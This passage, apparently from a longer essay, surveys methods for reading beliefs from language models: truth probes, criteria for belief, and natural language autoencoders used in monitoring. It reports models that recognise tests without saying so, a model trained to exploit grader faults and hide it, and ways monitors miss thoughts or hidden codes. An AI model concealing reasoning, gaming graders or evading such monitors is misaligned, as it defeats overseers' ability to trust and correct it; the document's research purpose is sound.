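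Christiano and colleagues restrict their problem to unambiguous questions. In a talk summary, Christiano calls such cases "straightforward", meaning that the model clearly has the knowledge and that it is easy to put into human terms. He argues that eliciting knowledge in these cases alone would achieve much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely.

Christiano and colleagues argue that an AI system doesn't need to explain everything to people, as long as it keeps them safe while they work out the harder questions. They sketch a scheme in which a person judges only what happens to her over the next day or so and chooses whom to trust with later decisions. She would usually choose a slightly older version of herself, who would then choose again. Questions that need unfamiliar concepts could wait until someone in this series had learned them.

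The reporter's task would then be fairly modest. If a camera showed healthy people, the reporter would have to distinguish the ordinary explanation from alternatives such as a moving picture, actors or tiny machines that control people's neurons, but it wouldn't have to explain the machines. It could report that something beyond human understanding had happened, as long as it didn't report that everything was normal.

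Del Rivo gives a reason to expect agreement on such questions. Concepts of things people perceive, such as chairs, people or a particular diamond, probably won't become more alien as systems improve, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. Del Rivo expects more divergence in the theoretical concepts of physics and mathematics, and in specialised concepts that a system invents for its own tasks. People probably couldn't trace a system's reasoning through such concepts by inspecting it, but this might matter less if the system only has to answer questions.

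This is a good reply for a question like "Is there a person in the room?" Models trained on text and models trained on pictures already agree on broad everyday categories. But that agreement comes from ordinary cases, and the vault's owner most needs the answer when someone has set up an unusual case, such as by substituting a glass copy.

Some of the questions in the scheme also use concepts that nobody perceives directly. To choose whom to trust with tomorrow's decisions, a person has to judge whether her later self will have changed her mind for good reasons or because an AI system manipulated her. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that people's development could go wrong in many ways without seeming obviously wrong to them. "Manipulated" is at least as hard to define as "the same diamond", and an AI system might divide persuasion into categories that mix manipulation with legitimate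 persuasion.

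## Reading beliefs from a model's internal activity

Friedl and colleagues' theorem covers only training methods that depend on how an agent behaves. Researchers can also look for a system's beliefs in its internal activity, and this doesn't require the system to answer honestly.

Economists can pay people in a way that rewards them for reporting their beliefs honestly. For example, someone who gives a claim the probability x could receive 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it turns out to be true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out to be false. On average, they earn the most by stating the probability they believe. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. Since then, models have come to work routinely as agents, and their actions give more evidence of what they believe, but a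 dishonest agent could also act to mislead. Researchers have a great advantage over psychologists because they can read and change every number inside a model.

### Training a probe for truth

To train a probe for truth, researchers collect sentences that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". They run each sentence through the model and record the activity of one layer at the last word. This activity is a list of thousands of numbers, h. In the simplest kind of probe, they look for a list of weights w and a constant b such that

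w · h + b is positive for true sentences and negative for false ones.

The probe's weights define a "truth direction" in the model's activity. The probe never receives the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare using the probe to judging from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

The method assumes that the model has a feature matching the human concept "true", and that the labelled sentences single this feature out. The second assumption is doubtful even if the first holds. Researchers can only label settled claims, so they must leave out sentences like "humans have free will". Nearly every sentence they label as true is therefore also believed by most Westerners, accepted by scientists and checkable online by anyone. A probe that detects any of these properties will score about as well as one that detects truth.

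The owner of the diamond needs to know which property the probe detects. If it detects whether people would believe a statement, it has the same fault as a reporter that simulates a human observer, and will fail whenever a thief fools everybody. Calling it a truth probe makes this easy to overlook. Hewitt and colleagues warn that researchers want to find human-like concepts in networks, and that this desire affects how they judge whether a network's concept matches a human one.

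Some probes need no labels. Burns and colleagues trained theirs mainly to give opposite answers to a sentence and its negation, so researchers can include claims that nobody can check, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. A model shouldn't accept both "even" and "odd", whichever is true. Herrmann and Levinstein object that properties other than truth also fit this pattern, and again give the example of being believed by most Westerners.

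### When an internal state counts as a belief

Some critics say that a language model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution rewarded people for having descendants, and people still came to keep track of the truth about many things. They propose four conditions for calling an internal state a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

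- **Accuracy.** What researchers read from the state should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Someone learning a foreign speaker's language similarly assumes that the speaker is right about whether there are chairs in the room, but not about monetary policy.
- **Coherence.** The readings should roughly obey logic and probability. They should stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, and they should extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
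- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and job applicants.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state when it decides what to write.

To illustrate how a model might use a belief, they describe one that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers shift its internal activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then picks the newspaper, it was probably using that belief. Real cases are harder to judge, because true beliefs help a model whether it is informing people or deceiving them.

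These conditions are stricter than asking whether a probe can read something, but they don't settle which concept a state involves. Suppose a model had a single concept that merged "true" with "widely believed". On ordinary sentences, the concept would be accurate and coherent, it would work across subjects, and the model would use it. It would fail only on claims that are true but not widely believed, or widely believed but false. Smith and colleagues' criteria for a merged concept in children fill this gap, because they cover whether a child ever uses the two components separately and has any idea how they are related.

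Uniformity also depends partly on what researchers find convenient. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth piecemeal, and that better tools might reveal order in how it does so. Until then, they would not say that the model has a single representation of truth. Such a model would be much like diSessa's physics students, who often predict correctly without having a single concept of force.

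### When a probe fails on new sentences

Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell designed. The probes were very accurate on their original sentences, which included "Penguins can fly" but no negations, such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

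If half of the sentences contained a negation, a probe that ignored the word "not" would get about 80% of the plain ones right and about 20% of the negated ones, for a score near 50%. Such a probe might be detecting whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together, which is useful for a model to represent but isn't a belief about whether the sentence is true.

Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false seemed to differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. They considered the hypothesis that models represent truth for various kinds of statement but have no unified truth feature. Herrmann and Levinstein treat the finding as weak evidence against uniformity. It is weak partly because the best layer to probe may vary with the kind of statement. Marks and Tegmark also found that probes for logically complicated sentences worked better in later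 layers, perhaps because the model has to evaluate the parts before the whole.

Failure to carry over can therefore mean that the probe is poor, that the model has several truth-like concepts, or that it has none. If the probe is poor, a new one trained on both kinds of sentence should work on both, and also on a third kind it wasn't trained on. The third kind is needed because a flexible probe could learn a separate rule for each of the first two. If the model has several truth-like concepts, each will need its own probe, and changing the activity that one probe reads should alter the model's conclusions only for sentences of that kind. If the model has no concept of truth, the probes may still score well by detecting something that correlates with truth, but changing the activity they read won't alter the model's conclusions as a change of belief would.

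The result with negations counts against the simplest version of the first explanation, because extra training didn't fix the probes. We can't use it to choose between the other two, because it concerns only what a probe can read. A probe can also do worse than chance on a new domain. One that Laubrock fitted to news texts did so on chat messages, and testing it only on news would not have revealed the problem.

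### Turning activity into text

A probe can detect only what its designers chose to look for. Other tools can return any word or sentence. The Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved in *Circuits Updates*, lists words for the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. *LatentQA* trains a second language model to answer open-ended questions about the first model's activity. The training uses questions and answers that researchers generate, so the method works only where someone can supply the answers.

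Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a translator without any such answers. They used two copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation, which is a list of numbers from the model's internal activity, inserted where a word would normally go, and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reproduction is close to the original. Anthropic, where the researchers work, says the method is indirect because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly.

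The score is a form of R²:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean).

Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text the model had read so far. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activity mentioned Russian well before it answered, and in one case before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. This led the researchers to training data in which somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

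In another test, the model was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into numbers. When they added the difference between the two to the model's activity, the model switched to a rhyme about a mouse or a house about half the time. The description had evidently identified something the model was using.

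A common objection is that a translator might ignore the activity and guess from the surrounding text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The translators had learned only from the original models, yet they named the secret word in 14% to 27% of the places tested. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because the hints could have helped the translators guess. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a more direct check for a related method, swapping in activity from elsewhere to see whether the reading changes with it.

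Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, also recovered most of the secret words, by translating the difference between the altered model's activity and the original's. A translator still worked after light further training of its model, and performance dropped noticeably only for the largest model. This is encouraging for anyone who has to keep a translator working through updates, but learning to hide a word such as "moon" doesn't require a new concept, so the result may not extend to updates that teach a model new concepts.

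### How fluent wording can hide a mismatch

A description can be good enough to reconstruct the activity and still be false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description with two claims about an internal state. The first is that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activity. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

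Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own measurements partly support this. Their descriptions often contained false claims about the text the model had read. For example, one named a particular Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records in general. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but among false claims, deleting those on a related subject did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the score rewards claims that are close to the text, and rewards true claims only because they tend to be close. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, which is hard to explain if the training favoured truth.

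All of these claims were about the text, so anyone can check them by reading it. That doesn't work for claims such as "the model suspects a trap," and Šekrst and Geld note that these are the claims people most want the tool for.

The method also favours human wording whether or not it fits. The verbalizer starts from summaries Claude wrote in ordinary English, and a penalty keeps its later wording close to that style. In early runs without this preparation, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers had to impose readable English, so it isn't evidence that the model's concepts are the ones the English words express.

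Using two copies of the same model makes this worse. Suppose a model had one internal state for both "true" and "widely believed". The verbalizer might describe that state as "a factual claim" in an encyclopedia article and as "common knowledge" in a conversation. If the reconstructor is a copy that attaches both phrases to the same state, it can restore the activity from either. Each description would suit its context and score well, but a human reader would conclude that the model had two concepts. The result resembles Kuhn's disjointed text, except that the reader never sees an original. A historian who translates "phlogiston" differently in every line can see that the original uses a single word.

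Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the descriptions don't contain messages hidden in the choice of words. These tests can't detect whether the model uses ordinary words with unusual meanings. If it used "true" in an unusual sense, the reconstructor would interpret "correct" or "vrai" in the same sense.

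Using a different model as the translator might help. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which proposes a training method for making descriptions more accurate, found that a small model could read the activity of larger models better than translators built from those larger models. But models trained on much the same text may share the same unusual concepts.

### Use in monitoring

Developers have begun to rely on these tools before anyone has settled such questions. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning,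 and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that translate activity into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but according to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute likewise warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well.

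Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests illustrate what can go wrong. The researchers wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 could tell that it was being tested, even when it didn't say so. They translated its activity at 50 random points in each response and counted the model as aware if any description referred to a test. By this measure, it was aware of being tested in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test in its own words.

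On another evaluation, which tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the translator detected awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it. The 50 points usually fell outside the short passage where the model wrote about being tested, and even descriptions of activity right next to that passage didn't mention it. The translator can't be a primary defence because it can miss thoughts that the model has written down.

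The choice of layer also affects what a translator reveals. The researchers examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit known faults in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. An AI auditor using a translator for one layer could work out the model's motive without seeing the training data. A translator for a later layer revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but did not mention the scoring system that explained them. The auditor's success with the earlier layer is the best evidence so far that translation into text can reveal something a model conceals. It is weak evidence about mismatched concepts, though, because the model had learned about the faults from documents in plain English.

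### What the tests for awareness leave open

To validate their measure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with real use, rewrote tests to look more realistic, and pushed the model's activity towards or away from awareness of testing. The measure moved in the expected direction each time. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would have moved the same way.

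To separate the two interpretations, researchers need cases where they predict different results. The study contains a few. It included real messages that had been flagged as harmful, which can resemble safety tests, and detected little awareness in deployment traffic overall. But two of 50 real programming sessions triggered the measure, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure seems to have responded to the topic of testing and not to a belief about being tested. Two cases are weak evidence, but one well-chosen case where the interpretations conflict can be more informative than many results that fit both.

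### A test battery for two concepts

Smith and colleagues' experiments with steel and aluminium suggest a more systematic way to look for such conflicts. The set of tests described here is a proposal based on those experiments, not an established test, and its predictions are inferences. It uses "true" and "widely believed" because an ordinary truth probe is most likely to confuse these two concepts.

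The four blocks have a counterpart in four kinds of claim:

| | Widely believed | Not widely believed |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is the capital of France | The summit farthest from the Earth's centre is Chimborazo, in Ecuador |
| False | The colour red makes bulls angry | Penguins can fly |

An ordinary training set contains mostly claims like the ones about Paris and penguins, where truth and popular belief agree, so each nearly determines the other. The claims about bulls and Chimborazo, where the two differ, serve the same purpose as the misleading blocks. Famous misconceptions aren't ideal, however, because people usually write about them to correct them. Invented cases give better control. For example, a prompt can describe a bridge that appears in no training text, then give an engineer's measurement of how much it can carry and a poll of what the townspeople think. Researchers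 can vary the measurement and the poll independently.

Researchers should use several tasks on the same material. They could ask the model whether the bridge can carry a ten-tonne lorry, read the probe's output, and ask the model to plan a delivery, which depends on what the bridge can bear. They could also ask it to predict whether the townspeople will object to the delivery, which depends on what the townspeople believe. If the model has both concepts, it should base its plan on the measurement and its prediction on the poll.

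The same facts should appear in contexts that differ in ways irrelevant to both concepts, such as a news report and a chat, to test whether the model's answers follow truth in one and popularity in the other. If the model consistently uses each concept for the questions it suits, that would suggest it has two concepts. Switching between them for no good reason would suggest a merged concept, although the adults who misjudged floating cubes show that this isn't proof by itself.

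In studies of children, the hardest possibility to rule out was that they had two concepts connected by a belief. Similarly, a model may have separate concepts of truth and popularity and still use popularity as evidence of truth, which is often sensible. Giving the model a reliable measurement of the bridge can test this. If the model uses the poll only as evidence, the poll should no longer affect its answer, just as most children wanted to lift the wax and clay balls instead of judging them by size. If the poll still changes the answer, the model is using popularity as more than evidence.

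The reverse test is also useful, since some of the children let density affect their judgments of weight. If the model is given a reliable poll of the townspeople, an engineer's measurement shouldn't affect its answer about what they thought when they were polled.

Negations and conjunctions can also distinguish truth from popular belief. The claim that hafnium has the atomic number 72 is true and its negation is false, but neither is widely believed because hardly anyone has an opinion about it. Two true claims always make a true conjunction, but if 60% of people believe one claim and 60% believe another, as few as 20% may believe both. Popular belief is therefore less coherent than Herrmann and Levinstein's objection suggests, and a consistency test could exclude it if researchers chose the right sentences.

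Finally, researchers can ask the model how the concepts are related, such as whether most people could be wrong about the bridge. A language model will probably answer sensibly because it has processed a lot of text about popular errors. A sensible answer is weaker evidence from a model than from a child, because the model, like the reader of vampire novels, may be able to repeat the distinction without using it. Its answers are stronger evidence if they agree with its plans.

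The table shows what each state predicts.

| Test | Only "widely believed" | Two concepts, with popularity as evidence | One merged concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but unpopular claims, and popular errors | Follows popularity | Follows truth where the model has better evidence | Follows either one, depending on irrelevant context |
| An obscure truth and its negation | Rejects both | Accepts the truth and rejects its negation | Varies with context |
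| Is the bridge strong enough, given both measurement and poll? | Follows the poll | Follows the measurement | The poll sometimes interferes |
| What did the townspeople think, given both? | Follows the poll | Follows the poll | The measurement sometimes interferes |
| Changing the internal activity | Answers about truth and popularity change together | Researchers can change either answer alone | Answers about truth and popularity change together |

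Researchers should apply the battery to the probe and to the model's behaviour separately. If the model uses the measurement to plan deliveries but the probe's output matches the poll, the model has the concept of truth and the probe fails to detect it. This is probably the most likely result for a capable language model, given how much people write about misconceptions. If both switch unpredictably between the measurement and the poll, a merged concept becomes more plausible.

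With a translator from activity into text, researchers could run another quick check by replacing "a factual claim" with "a popular belief" in a description and seeing whether the activity reconstructed from it changes. If it hardly changes in any context, the reconstructor doesn't distinguish the two phrases, and the fluency of the descriptions has made a mismatch hard to see. If it does change, researchers could add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activity to test whether the model uses the distinction, as with the rabbit and the mouse.

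Some of these tests already exist. Herrmann and Levinstein used negations, for which a truth probe and a probe for familiar pairings should give different results. Marks and Tegmark changed the model's activity along their truth directions to see whether its judgments changed. The tests of awareness manipulated one state in several ways, but included few cases where competing interpretations predict different results.

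The battery also has a limit with models that it doesn't have with children. Psychologists know the difference between weight and density, so they can always make another misleading block. A probe that passed every test about bulls and bridges might still track what experts believe rather than what is true, and researchers could detect this only with claims that the model gets right and the experts get wrong. In mathematics, for example, if a model has proved a theorem that most mathematicians expected to be false, and a computer has checked the proof, a probe for truth and a probe for expert opinion should give different answers. Nobody has an equivalent check for a vault that no expert understands.
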